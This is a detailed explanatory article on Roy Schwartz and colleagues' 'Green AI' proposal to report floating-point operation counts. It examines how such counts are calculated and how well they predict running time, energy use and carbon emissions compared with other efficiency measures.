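# Roy Schwartz's proposal to report floating-point operations as a measure of AI efficiency

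## What did Schwartz and his co-authors propose, and how are the operations counted?

Floating-point operations (FPO) are the additions and multiplications that a computer performs on decimal numbers. Neural networks, the programs behind most of today's AI, consist almost entirely of these operations, so the total number roughly indicates how much computing went into a piece of AI research. In 2019, four researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, proposed that AI papers report this total alongside the accuracy of their results.

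The four were Roy Schwartz and Jesse Dodge, who contributed equally; Noah Smith, who also worked at the University of Washington; and Oren Etzioni, then the institute's chief executive. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) made the proposal public on the preprint server arXiv in July 2019. A revised version (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) appeared in the December 2020 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. Schwartz has since returned to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where he earned his doctorate.

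### Red AI and Green AI

The growth of computing in their field troubled Schwartz and his co-authors. They started from an estimate in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* that the computation behind the largest training runs had risen 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018, doubling every three or four months. Etzioni told Boyle (2019), in *AI researchers want to make it easier to be green*, that many sciences argue about whether to report costs, but that AI differed in "the stunning escalation". Yet the public leaderboards that rank AI systems typically listed accuracy and left out the resources used to achieve it.

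To find out how much researchers cared about efficiency, Schwartz and his co-authors took 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted what each claimed as its main contribution. They found that 90% of the papers from ACL (language), 80% of those from NeurIPS (machine learning in general) and 75% of those from CVPR (computer vision) targeted accuracy or something like it. Only 10% at ACL and 20% at CVPR argued for a new efficiency result. The share at NeurIPS was higher, at 55%, because many of its papers prove how quickly a method converges, which Schwartz and his co-authors counted as a concern with efficiency. The sample is small, and if each conference supplied twenty papers, a single paper changes its figure by five percentage points, but the gap between accuracy and efficiency at ACL and CVPR is far wider than that.

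Schwartz and his co-authors used "Red AI" for research that pursues higher accuracy through massive computation while disregarding the computational cost. Green AI takes that cost into account and treats efficiency as a main criterion alongside accuracy. Their 2019 definition was stricter, requiring Green AI to produce new results "without increasing computational cost, and ideally reducing it". Under the 2020 definition, research only had to consider the cost and encourage a reduction. A later systematic review, also called *Green AI* (2025), lists the 2020 wording as Schwartz's definition and describes his formulation as the widely cited reference point for the term.

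Schwartz and Dodge each described a worry behind the proposal in a podcast interview, Practical AI's *Green AI* (2021). Schwartz was worried about the environment. He cycled to work and turned off the lights when he left a room, but the graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most neural networks run) at his office gave off a great deal of heat. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts estimated that one very large experiment had emitted as much carbon dioxide as five cars do in their lifetimes, and Schwartz was sorry to see his suspicion confirmed. Dodge was worried about access to research. When he began his doctorate in 2013, he could often run his experiments on a second-hand laptop. By 2019 many models no longer fitted on a single GPU, and he thought that perhaps 1% of researchers could afford the largest experiments. The paper's stated goal is therefore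 that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" should be able to write work fit for a top conference.

### The cost of a result

The authors put the cost of an AI result, R, into one line:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so doubling any one of the three quantities doubles the cost. E is the cost of processing a single example, such as an image or a piece of text. It tends to rise with the size of the model, and models were growing fast. Google's BERT-large, from 2018, had about 350 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion.

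D is the number of examples in the training data. BERT-large learned from 3 billion word fragments, and a later Google model, T5-11B, from a trillion. H is the number of times researchers train the model while looking for good hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training starts. Researchers at DeepMind tried 1,500 combinations of settings for one language model. A Google team that used a program to search for the best network design trained 12,800 networks.

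The equation is a simplification, as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge. Some hyperparameters change the amount of computation per example, so E and H are not really independent. The equation has no term for epochs, the number of times training goes through the whole dataset, or for data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the examples. E can also differ between training and use, for instance when a developer trains a large model to derive a smaller one that takes less computation to run. Multiplying by H assumes that every trial takes the same amount of computation, but researchers often test ideas on small models first. Schwartz and colleagues handle this better in the text of the proposal, where they ask for the total work across all the tuning experiments.

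The equation also counts only the operations used to produce the published result, not the millions of times a successful model may be used afterwards. In the Practical AI interview, however, Schwartz thought that everyday use probably did more environmental harm than the handful of giant experiments.

Schwartz and his co-authors wanted papers to report H, the term they most often leave out. A single pass through the finished model may take little computation even when the search for that model took an enormous amount. Morrison, Smith and Strubell give a recent example in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026); Smith also co-wrote *Green AI*. They logged the development of Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute, and found that experiments, failed runs and comparisons took 82.2% of the GPU-hours, or 6.85 million out of 8.34 million. Reporting only the final training runs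 would have understated the environmental impact roughly fivefold. In earlier work on simpler models, development had taken about half.

Commercial developers show the same pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. Experiments tend to leave processors idle more of the time than final runs do, so development would have a somewhat smaller share of operations than of spending. (Morrison and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, but it doesn't follow arithmetically.) Most of the operations would probably still occur outside the final run.

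### Counting additions and multiplications

In the 2019 abstract, Schwartz and his co-authors call for a "price tag" in money, but they go on to recommend counting floating-point operations (FPO), chiefly because the count does not depend on the hardware. They avoid the more common abbreviation, FLOPs, because people use it inconsistently. It may mean a total number of operations, while the nearly identical FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of processor speed.

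Researchers can calculate the count without running the model. They assign a value to each of two base operations, ADD and MUL, and use these values to work out the count for every larger operation. They calculate the count for a weighted sum from its additions and multiplications, for a layer from its weighted sums, and for the network from its layers.

Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla (2021), in *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations*, give the formulas. The basic step is the inner product, in which the computer multiplies two lists of n numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. That takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions. In a dense layer, the simplest kind, every output is an inner product of all the inputs with a list of weights. With 1,000 inputs, one output costs 1,000 + 999 operations. A layer with 1,000 outputs therefore needs

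1,000 × (1,000 + 999) = 1,999,000 operations,

or about 2 million for each example. (Most layers also add a constant to each output, which brings the total to exactly 2 million.) The usual shorthand is twice the number of inputs times the number of outputs.

Training takes more operations than that. The forward pass produces an answer, and a backward pass then works out how to adjust each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it needs two products of the same size, one for the weights and one for the signal passed back to the previous layer. OpenAI therefore multiplies the forward count by three. Our layer then needs 6 million operations per training example. One run through a million examples takes 6 × 10¹², and if the researchers train it 20 times to settle the hyperparameters, the total is 1.2 × 10¹⁴. That is 60 million times the figure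 for one forward pass, and both are correct FPO counts of the same layer, so an FPO figure means little unless its author states what it covers.

By current standards, 10¹⁴ operations is tiny. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses that figure for the early deep learning models of about 2010, and in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026) he puts the largest models of 2025 above 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

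Google's search through 12,800 network designs illustrates the equation. OpenAI estimated that a forward pass took 10 billion multiply-accumulates (one multiplication followed by one addition) per image. Doubling this to count both operations, and tripling it for training, gives 60 billion operations per image. Each network was trained on 50,000 images 50 times over, which makes 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per network and 1.9 × 10²¹ for the whole search. OpenAI also estimated the total from the hardware. Running 800 GPUs for 28 days, at an assumed third of their top speed, gives 2.8 × 10²¹ operations. This is about 50% higher than the first estimate, within the factor of two or three that OpenAI was aiming for.

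Image models rely mostly on convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture and compute an inner product at every position. When the output has the same width and height as the input, the count is

2 · K1 · K2 · Cin · W · H · Cout

K1 and K2 are the sides of the kernel, and W and H are the width and height of the image (H does not refer to hyperparameters here). Cin and Cout are the numbers of input and output channels, the layers of values, such as red, green and blue, that make up an image. For a 3 × 3 kernel on an image of 56 × 56 points, with 64 input and 64 output channels, the formula gives about 231 million operations. That is more than a hundred times as many as our dense layer, although the convolution has fewer than 37,000 weights and the dense layer has a million, because the convolution applies each weight at all 3,136 points of the image.

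The factor of 2 at the front often causes confusion. Modern processors can carry out a multiplication and the addition after it as one instruction, so some authors count the pair as one operation, which halves every total. Asperti and colleagues count two. *Green AI* defines FPO in terms of separate additions and multiplications, but its chart seems to count each pair as one. The chart uses numbers from a public counting tool and gives 11.6 billion FPO per image for ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers. OpenAI's figure for what is evidently the same network is 11.4 billion multiply-accumulates, as these pairs are called, or nearly 23 billion operations.

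Comparisons within the chart are still valid despite this, provided that the tool treated every model alike. The smallest ResNet in the chart, with 18 layers, needs 1.8 billion operations per image and classifies 70.1% of test images correctly. The 101-layer version needs 7.8 billion and reaches 77.4%. The 152-layer version needs almost 50% more operations than the 101-layer version and gains one more percentage point. Schwartz and colleagues wanted readers to be able to see this kind of trade-off.

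In 2019 the available tools for counting operations did not cover every building block of modern models, and Schwartz and his co-authors urged the makers of neural-network software to build operation counting into their products. They also acknowledged that the count omits some things that use energy and cost money, such as memory.

### The rest of the proposal

Reporting FPO was one part of a larger programme. In the abstract for his talk *Green AI*, Schwartz reduces the programme to two ideas: researchers should report their computational budgets more often, and the field should judge work by its efficiency as well as its accuracy.

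*Green AI* recommends reporting curves as well as totals, because which of two models is better can depend on how much computing a researcher has available. One may do well after five trials and the other only after fifty. Dodge, Schwartz, Smith and two colleagues had worked out how to calculate the best score a researcher should expect from a given budget, and the paper recommends publishing that curve. It also suggests showing how a model performs after training on 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), so that someone with a small budget has a result to compete with. Dodge argued on Practical AI that this costs little, since a team that has spent a million dollars on training might spend another $10,000 on testing the model along the way. Most papers gave no measure of efficiency, and his minimum request, looser than the paper's, was that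 authors "just report something", whether FPO, a training curve or the results of the hyperparameter search.

In the other half of their proposal, Schwartz and his co-authors asked conferences to tell reviewers that a paper can deserve acceptance for its efficiency, even if it does not beat the accuracy record. Schwartz recalled that he and his colleagues had struggled to find a venue for a method that was five times faster but no more accurate. By early 2021 they had helped to set up a conference track for such work. Schwartz and his co-authors also praised organisations that release their trained models, because others can then adapt a model instead of paying to train it again.

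That last point depends on someone having already trained the large model, and Schwartz and his co-authors did not want to stop such training. They called Red AI valuable but thought it had been "overly dominant", and they described Green AI as an option and "not an exclusive mandate".

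## Why count operations rather than carbon, electricity, running time or parameters?

Schwartz and his co-authors wanted a measure for comparing models rather than the machines they ran on. Ideally, they wrote, it should be "stable across different labs, at different times, and using different hardware". In *Green AI*, they found a fault in each of four measures already in use and chose FPO instead.

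### Carbon, electricity and running time

Green AI aims to reduce carbon emissions, which is a reason to report them, but the emissions from a job depend on how the local power stations generate electricity. Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints* that, on 2017 averages, the same job emits 30 times as much carbon in Estonia as in Quebec. Estonia runs mainly on oil shale and Quebec mostly on hydroelectric power. Emissions also vary with the time of day. In California, a daytime run emits about two-thirds as much as a night-time run because the state has a lot of solar power.

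Henderson and colleagues also compared two models that translate English into French. They measured the electricity each model used on 1,000 random strings of words, then calculated the emissions on different grids. The two models' emissions differed by 0.09 grams in Quebec and 3.04 grams in Estonia, although each model's electricity use was the same in both calculations.

Emissions depend on the machine and the grid as well as the number of operations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job takes 10¹⁸ operations. A machine that performs 10¹¹ operations per joule uses 2.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh) on it, and a machine that performs 2 × 10¹⁰ per joule uses 13.9 kWh. The job emits about 83 grams on the first machine if its grid emits 30 grams per kWh, and 12.5 kilograms on the second if its grid emits 900 grams per kWh. The second figure is 150 times the first because the machine uses 5 times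 as much energy and the grid emits 30 times as much per kWh. The FPO count is the same in both cases. A researcher with the first machine and grid could run a model that needs a hundred times as many operations and still report lower emissions than a colleague with the second.

Schwartz and his co-authors first called it "impractical" to measure the exact carbon emissions of an AI result. By the end of 2020, they called it only "difficult". Henderson and colleagues had by then released software for tracking emissions.

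Electricity use correlates with carbon emissions but does not depend on the grid, and GPUs often report how much they draw. However, it depends on the machine, as the invented job shows. In 2019 Schwartz and his co-authors thought this ruled out a fair comparison between models, but they later limited the objection to models developed on different machines. That concedes a lot, because a laboratory can often run all the models it wants to compare on one machine. Henderson and colleagues suggest doing so, and their leaderboard ranks methods by energy rather than carbon so that location and time of day do not distort the ranking.

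Electricity use is hard to measure. On a shared machine, the processor's built-in meter includes other people's jobs, so the software from Henderson and colleagues has to assign each job a share. The GPU's own reading leaves out the rest of the computer. In *Efficiency Pentathlon*, Peng, Cao and colleagues (2023) attached a meter to a server's power cables and ran translation models on one GPU. Even at full capacity, the GPU drew only a third of the machine's power. Earlier research had put the GPU share at about 70% during training.

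Running time is the easiest of these to record. In a random sample of 100 papers from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, Henderson and colleagues found that 45 reported some measure of running time, one reported energy and none reported carbon. Schwartz and his co-authors call running time a natural measure because a faster model does less work if everything else is equal. But other conditions are seldom equal, since a run also speeds up on newer chips or more processor cores and slows down when other jobs share the machine.

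### Parameters

A model has the same number of parameters on every machine. Schwartz and his co-authors accept that this number correlates with the amount of work a model does and, more closely, with the memory it needs. But they object that different designs use their parameters differently, so two models with the same number of parameters can do very different amounts of work.

Schwartz and his co-authors chart image classifiers using numbers from ptflops, the tool described in *Flops counter for convolutional networks in pytorch framework*. AlexNet, from 2012, has 61.1 million parameters, slightly more than ResNet-152's 60.2 million. Yet ResNet-152 needs 16 times as many operations per image, and it classifies 78.4% of test images correctly, compared with 56.4% for AlexNet. Nearly all of AlexNet's parameters are in dense layers, while ResNet consists mostly of convolutional layers, which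 reuse each weight across the image.

Parameter count can also be a misleading guide to memory use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models*, describe two image classifiers of similar accuracy. MobileNetV2 is 4.6 times smaller than ResNet-18, but its peak memory use is 1.8 times higher, because the intermediate results take up more room than the parameters.

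Schwartz and his co-authors also used the chart to show how much extra computation small gains in accuracy had come to require. Going from ResNet to a later design, ResNeXt, took almost 35% more operations and raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. They saw similar patterns in the chart's other increases, but the last step, from DPN-107 to SENet-154, took only 13% more operations and raised accuracy by 1.6 points. The documentation of ptflops also lists a model that the chart leaves out, SE-ResNeXt-101. It is slightly more accurate than DPN-107, at 80.2% against 79.7%, and needs fewer than half the operations, a difference that accuracy scores alone don't show.

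| Measure | Depends on the local grid? | Depends on the machine? | Main weakness as a basis for comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | Yes | Yes | Vary with place and hour |
| Electricity | No | Yes | Needs a meter, and the same machine for every model |
| Running time | No | Yes | Varies with other jobs and the number of cores |
| Parameters | No | No | Models of equal size can do very different amounts of work |
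| FPO | No | No, if calculated from the model's design | Leaves out memory and communication between components |

### What the count gains and loses by leaving out hardware

If a new model takes half as long to run as an old one, the improvement may come from the design or from the chip. A drop in FPO can't come from the chip, because the count doesn't depend on hardware. Schwartz and his co-authors thought that choices about models and algorithms had caused most of the recent growth in computation, so they wanted a measure that reflects those choices. They also encouraged researchers to use efficient hardware, but treated that as a separate matter.

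The count is also convenient because it needs no meter and a laboratory can calculate it before paying for a training run. PyTorch, a widely used software package for neural networks, now has a built-in counter. PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* explains that the counter applies a formula to each operation based on the dimensions of the data. AIcrowd's *flop counting model*, the guide to a newer counting tool, gives the same reason for preferring operations to clock time: the same code produces the same count on any hardware.

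The disadvantage of FPO is that it doesn't reflect savings from hardware. In the invented example, moving the job from the worse machine to the better one cuts its electricity use by 80% but leaves the count at 10¹⁸. Lower numerical precision has a similar effect. When Peng and colleagues switched their largest translation model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, it processed text almost twice as fast and used half the energy or less. The FPO stayed the same because a multiplication counts as one operation at either precision.

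Tornede, Tornede and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* that a measure of a method's efficiency should not depend on hardware, but a measure of an experiment's environmental footprint must. A wasteful method tested briefly on an old laptop can have a smaller footprint than an efficient one tested on a hundred datasets in a modern computing centre. They cite David Patterson and colleagues, who found that the choice of model, data centre and processor can together change the carbon footprint by a factor of up to 1,000. FPO would reflect only the part of that change that comes from the model, so it is better suited to comparing designs than to addressing the environmental concern that Schwartz started from.

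### Is the count really the same everywhere?

Tornede and colleagues go further and classify FPO itself as hardware-dependent. A compiler, which turns code into processor instructions, optimises the code differently for different chips, so the number of operations carried out can vary. This is a fair objection to counts taken from the processor while a program runs. fvcore's *flop count*, the guide to a counting tool from Meta, also describes such counts as dependent on hardware and implementation. It warns that one method for Intel processors can give a figure three to four times too low, because a single instruction may act on several numbers at once.

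Schwartz and his co-authors proposed calculating the count from the model's design, so no compiler can change it. But the count may not match the number of operations the machine performs. *Green AI* says both that FPO "directly computes the amount of work done by the running machine" and that it does not depend on the hardware. These claims can conflict. Zhang and colleagues point out that cuDNN, a software library from NVIDIA, can compute the same convolution in several ways that need different numbers of operations. A formula based on the layer's dimensions gives the same count for all of them.

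Schwartz and his co-authors knew that two implementations of one model can do very different amounts of work, and they wanted the field to give credit for good ones. A count based on a model's dimensions often gives no credit for an efficient implementation. One example is attention, the part of a language model that relates each word fragment to others. In many models, attention relates each fragment only to earlier ones, so a program can skip nearly half of the comparisons. The counter in PyTorch's *flop_counter.py* doesn't account for this, according to comments in its code.

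Counting operations can make a good implementation look less efficient. Some attention programs save memory by calculating one large matrix product a second time instead of storing it. PyTorch's counter includes the repeated product, so it counts five products for the backward pass instead of the four needed by a program that stored the result.

Differences in counting conventions cause a larger discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether to count simpler steps, such as activation functions, and whether a multiply-accumulate is one operation or two. PyTorch counts two, so multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2 · m · n · k operations. (A note above its formula for convolutions says that only multiplications count, but the formula then doubles the result.) fvcore, which also analyses PyTorch models, counts one, as does AIcrowd's tool. fvcore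 also carries a warning that a flop is "not a well-defined concept". Changing tools can therefore halve the reported operation count for the same model.

The documentation of ptflops confirms that the chart in *Green AI* counts each multiplication and addition pair as one operation. It describes the tool as computing "multiply-add operations" and lists the results under "MACs" (multiply-accumulates). By the paper's definition of FPO, the chart's figures should be about twice as high. The mistake is understandable, because the documentation's sample code printed the same result under the label "Flops".

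Even a single tool can produce different counts for the same model. *Flops counting tool for neural networks in pytorch framework* describes the current version of ptflops, which has two counting methods. For one image model, they give 17.61 and 16.86 billion multiply-accumulates, and the documentation marks the higher figure as wrong. PyTorch's counter assigns zero to any operation that it neither supports nor can break down into supported operations.

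The count also depends on the size of the input. The older ptflops documentation lists 2.85 billion multiply-accumulates for the classifier Inception v3 on images of 224 × 224 pixels, and 5.73 billion on images of 299 × 299. The newer documentation lists 5.75 billion for the smaller size, which looks like a labelling error.

Most discrepancies between operation counts are easy to fix if a paper names its counting tool, convention and input size, because readers can then convert the figure or repeat the count. Differences between implementations are harder to deal with, because a count that includes them applies only to a particular program, and sometimes only to a particular chip.

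### Running every model on one server

Another way to compare models fairly is to run them all on the same machine. Peng and colleagues built Efficiency Pentathlon for this purpose at the Allen Institute for AI. Jesse Dodge and Noah Smith, two of the four *Green AI* authors, worked on it, but Schwartz and Etzioni did not.

Researchers submit their code and trained model to a dedicated server with two GPUs and two conventional processors. The server runs one job at a time, so that no other work interferes, and records five things:

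- throughput, the amount of data the model processes per second;
- latency, the delay before it responds;
- memory use;
- energy use, from which it also estimates carbon emissions;
- the number of parameters.

Peng and colleagues leave out FPO because they regard it as a poor guide to speed and energy use in practice. To measure energy use, they read a meter on the power cables and subtract what the machine draws when idle. The manufacturer rates the meter as accurate to within 1.2%.

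The server tests each model in four situations. In the first, the model receives inputs in batches of a fixed size, as in most research. In the second, the batch size varies at random, as it would for an online service with unpredictable traffic. In the third, the model receives one input at a time, as it would in a phone assistant. In the fourth, it receives all the inputs at once, as when someone translates a whole book.

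The translation results show why Peng and colleagues wanted several measures. WMT19-Meta has more than four times as many parameters as OPUS, yet the two models were about equal in latency, memory and energy use, and WMT19-Meta translated much better. OPUS had higher throughput, so someone translating a book might reasonably choose it, while someone building a phone assistant would probably choose WMT19-Meta.

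In exchange, Pentathlon is considerably less general. Its results apply to one server, and Peng and colleagues note that models can rank differently on other chips. They planned to add smaller devices, including a smartphone. They began with language models only, and the largest translation model they tested had 4.7 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020. Developers must also submit a working model. A company that keeps its models secret is unlikely to do that, but it could publish an FPO figure without revealing the model.

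Pentathlon also measures only the use of a finished model. Peng and colleagues chose this because use accounts for most of the computing over a model's lifetime, but the benchmark leaves out the training runs and hyperparameter searches that Schwartz and his co-authors most wanted papers to report.

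## How well does the count predict running time, energy and cost?

Schwartz and his co-authors became more cautious between 2019 and 2020 about how well FPO predicts running time and energy use. In the first version of *Green AI*, they described FPO as "strongly correlated" with a model's running time. In the revised version, they wrote "often correlated" and added that the count does not always follow running time or energy use. They also added a limitation, listed first, that energy use depends partly on communication between a computer's components, which FPO leaves out. The only limitations they had mentioned in 2019 concerned memory and the quality of the implementation. Their evidence on energy came from an experiment by Henderson and colleagues.

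### Two sizes of one design, or two designs

Henderson and colleagues ran a single image through each of a set of pretrained image classifiers 50,000 times and recorded the time and energy. They repeated the experiment four times. They measured how well FPO predicted the results using R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Across different designs, FPO accounted for almost none of the variation, with an R² of 0.083 for energy and 0.005 for time. Within VGG, a family of classifiers that stack the same type of layer to different depths, R² was 0.999 for energy and 0.998 for time.

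FPO is therefore a good guide for choosing between a small VGG and a large one, but a poor guide for choosing between VGG and another design. Likewise, a higher count probably means more time and energy among the ResNets compared in *Green AI*, but it is a much less reliable guide across the paper's five different designs.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues at Google, 2021) found a similar pattern when varying only the patch size of a Vision Transformer, a model that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. With patches of 8 × 8 pixels, the model needed 78.5 billion operations and took 7.17 milliseconds per image. With patches of 64 × 64, it needed 0.93 billion and took 0.11 milliseconds. The count fell 84-fold and the time 65-fold. The number of parameters rose from 86.5 million to 95.3 million, so anyone judging by parameters would have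 thought the slowest version was the most efficient.

The operation count predicted speed less reliably across different designs. EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers, was among the most accurate for a given number of operations. But when Dehghani and colleagues compared accuracy with the number of images processed per second, another family, Swin Transformers, did better. EfficientNet's developers had optimised it for a low operation count, which probably explains why it does better by that measure than by speed.

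Even within one design, how well the operation count predicts speed depends on how the model is enlarged. Dehghani and colleagues enlarged a small Vision Transformer in two ways, by adding layers and by widening them. A version with 48 layers needed about the same number of operations as a much wider, shallower one, and by that measure the deep version was clearly more efficient. Its advantage became doubtful when they measured speed. Layers have to run one after another, whereas a processor can do more of the work within a wider layer at the same time.

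Dehghani and colleagues advise researchers to report and plot all the efficiency measures they have, and to limit claims about efficiency to the set-up they tested. Schwartz and his co-authors had hoped that one standard measure would be enough.

### Why equal counts can take unequal times

Take two convolutional layers, each with 100 input and 100 output channels. One slides a 1 × 1 kernel over an image of 300 × 300 points, and the other slides a 10 × 10 kernel over 30 × 30 points. The convolution formula gives the same count for both:

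2 · 1 · 1 · 100 · 300 · 300 · 100 = 2 · 10 · 10 · 100 · 30 · 30 · 100 = 1.8 × 10⁹

However, the layer with the small kernel computes 9 million outputs, each the sum of 100 products, while the layer with the large kernel computes 90,000 outputs, each the sum of 10,000 products. A GPU has thousands of small cores that work at the same time, and it can easily divide 9 million short sums among them. With 90,000 long sums there are fewer separate jobs to divide, and if the GPU splits up a long sum, it has to combine the parts.

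Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, timed a series of layers, including this pair, on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU. As the kernel grew and the image shrank, the count stayed the same but the time rose roughly with the square of the kernel's width. They were repeating an experiment by Asperti and colleagues, who had found the same trend on a much weaker laptop GPU.

Memory traffic can also make layers with the same FPO take different amounts of time. In another test, Asperti and colleagues compared layers that each needed 327.68 million operations. A dense layer took 6.4 milliseconds, while a convolutional layer with a 1 × 1 kernel and a 4 × 4 image took 0.454 milliseconds, about a fourteenth of the time. They attributed the difference to parallelism, but memory traffic explains their figures at least as well. The dense layer has 16 times as many weights, and the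 GPU must fetch each one from memory to use it only once. Layers with half and a quarter of the dense layer's weights took almost exactly half and a quarter of its time.

Some designs that save operations make this problem worse. MobileNet, a family of small classifiers for phones, uses depthwise convolutions, which apply a kernel to one channel at a time instead of combining all the channels. These convolutions take few operations, but they also do little arithmetic on each value the processor fetches. Henderson and colleagues cite a measurement by Qin and colleagues in which depthwise convolutions accounted for 3.06% of a network's operations but 82.86% of its training time. On average, each of those operations took about 150 times as long as an operation elsewhere in the network.

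A model can therefore do more operations and still finish sooner. In *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026) trained seven image classifiers on the same pair of GPUs. The Vision Transformer ViT-B/16 needed 3.8 times as many operations per image as ConvNeXt-Tiny, which relies on large depthwise convolutions, but it finished training in 32,680 seconds, compared with 38,304 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Cortes and colleagues attribute this to memory traffic, which they did not measure, though other researchers had found the same bottleneck in ConvNeXt. Attention programs such as FlashAttention save time by repeating a calculation instead of storing its result, because repeating it is quicker than fetching the result from memory.

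Software also adds delays. In most research code, the computer's central processor launches each step of the model on the GPU. If the GPU finishes a step before the next one arrives, it sits idle, and the running time depends on how quickly the processor can launch steps. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Framework Tax*, found that for small batches of text or images, the running time stayed constant however many operations the batch required. At these batch sizes, widening the layers of BERT, a language model, did not increase the running time, but adding layers did because every layer needs more launches. Funnel Transformer, which saves operations by progressively compressing the text, was slower than BERT despite its lower count.

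Compiled software, which merges many small steps into fewer large ones, reduced these delays. For single inputs in 16-bit precision, one such program gave an average speed-up of 71% over PyTorch. But Fernandez and colleagues expect the problem to grow, since a faster GPU is idle for a larger share of the time. The delays may also explain part of the result from Henderson and colleagues, who processed one image at a time. Larger batches might have brought time and energy closer to the count.

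FPO also does not reflect numerical precision. Nguyen and Pan (2026), in *CARB*, found that the same network could use up to 1.37 times as much energy per operation with 32-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. This effect is smaller than the halving Peng and colleagues saw in a translation model. The benefit of lower precision also depends on other bottlenecks. Fernandez and colleagues found that it did not speed up small batches, because the GPU was waiting for instructions.

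### Correcting the count for parallelism

Asperti and colleagues thought they could repair the count for convolutional layers. They proposed multiplying it by a factor that allows for parallel work:

α = ((S_K + β · (S − S_K)) / S)^γ

S is the number of points in the image, and S_K is a minimum size that grows slowly with the kernel. Researchers find β and γ by timing a sample of layers on their own GPU. On the laptop GPU, β was 0.02 for 1 × 1 kernels and 0.001 for larger ones. A β this close to zero means extra image points add almost no time until the image becomes large. For the layer that took 0.454 milliseconds, the corrected count predicted 0.611, which is 35% too high, but the uncorrected count would have predicted about 6.4 milliseconds, the same as for the dense layer.

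The correction mostly failed in Barba Roque and Cruz's seven experiments on the RTX 4090. The predictions came within about 5% of the measured times in an experiment that varied channels and image size while holding the count constant. When the kernels grew, the predicted curve had the right shape but was off in scale, with a typical error of about 47% of the range of measured times. The formula underestimated the times in five of the seven experiments.

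Running time can jump suddenly as a layer grows, which makes it hard to predict with a smooth formula. Asperti and colleagues had timed 32 sizes in most of their experiments with growing layers, while Barba Roque and Cruz timed all 650 and found the jumps. In one experiment, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17–20% faster than their neighbours, so adding a channel could make a layer faster. In another, enlarging the kernel beyond 19 × 19 cut the time of a 150-channel layer from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds, making it faster than a 100-channel layer that needed fewer than half as many operations. Barba Roque and Cruz suspect that small changes in size can fill up a cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) or make NVIDIA's software switch to another method of convolution.

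The formula also ignores the number of channels, which made a large difference on the newer GPU. But the replication doesn't show whether the formula or the reconstruction was at fault. Asperti and colleagues had not published their timing code or the data behind β and γ, and their prediction code multiplies every result by 0.0375, a constant the paper doesn't mention. Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess at the missing steps. Their other finding, that layers with equal counts take different times, doesn't depend on these guesses.

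Both teams measured time, not energy, although Asperti and colleagues treat time as a good stand-in for energy. In training runs by Cortes and colleagues, however, ConvNeXt-Tiny used less energy than ViT-B/16 despite taking longer, because its GPUs drew about 240 watts on average, compared with about 330 for ViT-B/16.

### Measurements of energy

Several studies from 2026 compare FPO with energy directly. Nguyen and Pan ran 13,419 variants of ResNet on an RTX 5090, a recent consumer GPU. Cortes and colleagues trained their seven classifiers on 10,000 images, once each. Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026), in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, used an automated search to design small classifiers and measured what they consumed in use. The table gives the correlation coefficients, where 1 means that energy rises in a perfect straight line with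 FPO and 0 means no such relationship. (Squaring the coefficient gives R².)

| Study | Models | What the researchers measured | Correlation of FPO with energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | Classifiers of different designs | Use, one image at a time | 0.29 |
| Henderson and colleagues | VGG only | Use, one image at a time | 1.00 |
| Nguyen and Pan | ResNet variants | Use, in batches of 1 to 256 | 0.91 |
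| Cortes and colleagues | Seven classifiers of different designs | Training | 0.85 |
| Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues | Small classifiers from a search | Use | 0.26 |

Nguyen and Pan's result is close to what the VGG experiment would suggest, since all their networks belong to one broad family. The networks also range from 8 to 200 layers and vary 40-fold in width, and a wide range of sizes tends to produce a high correlation. Even so, the energy per operation fell 5.9-fold between batches of 1–4 images and batches of 17–64, a much larger effect than precision had. Multiplying an FPO count by a fixed energy per operation could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of energy use, even for a ResNet.

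Cortes and colleagues found a high correlation between FPO and energy across different designs, which seems to contradict Henderson and colleagues. Ranking their seven models by FPO gives the same order as ranking them by energy. But the models range from 0.113 billion to 33.7 billion operations per image, so most of the ranking was easy to get right. Models with similar counts could use very different amounts of energy. ConvNeXt-Tiny needed only 2% more operations than the Vision Transformer ViT-B/32 but used 3.1 times as much energy.

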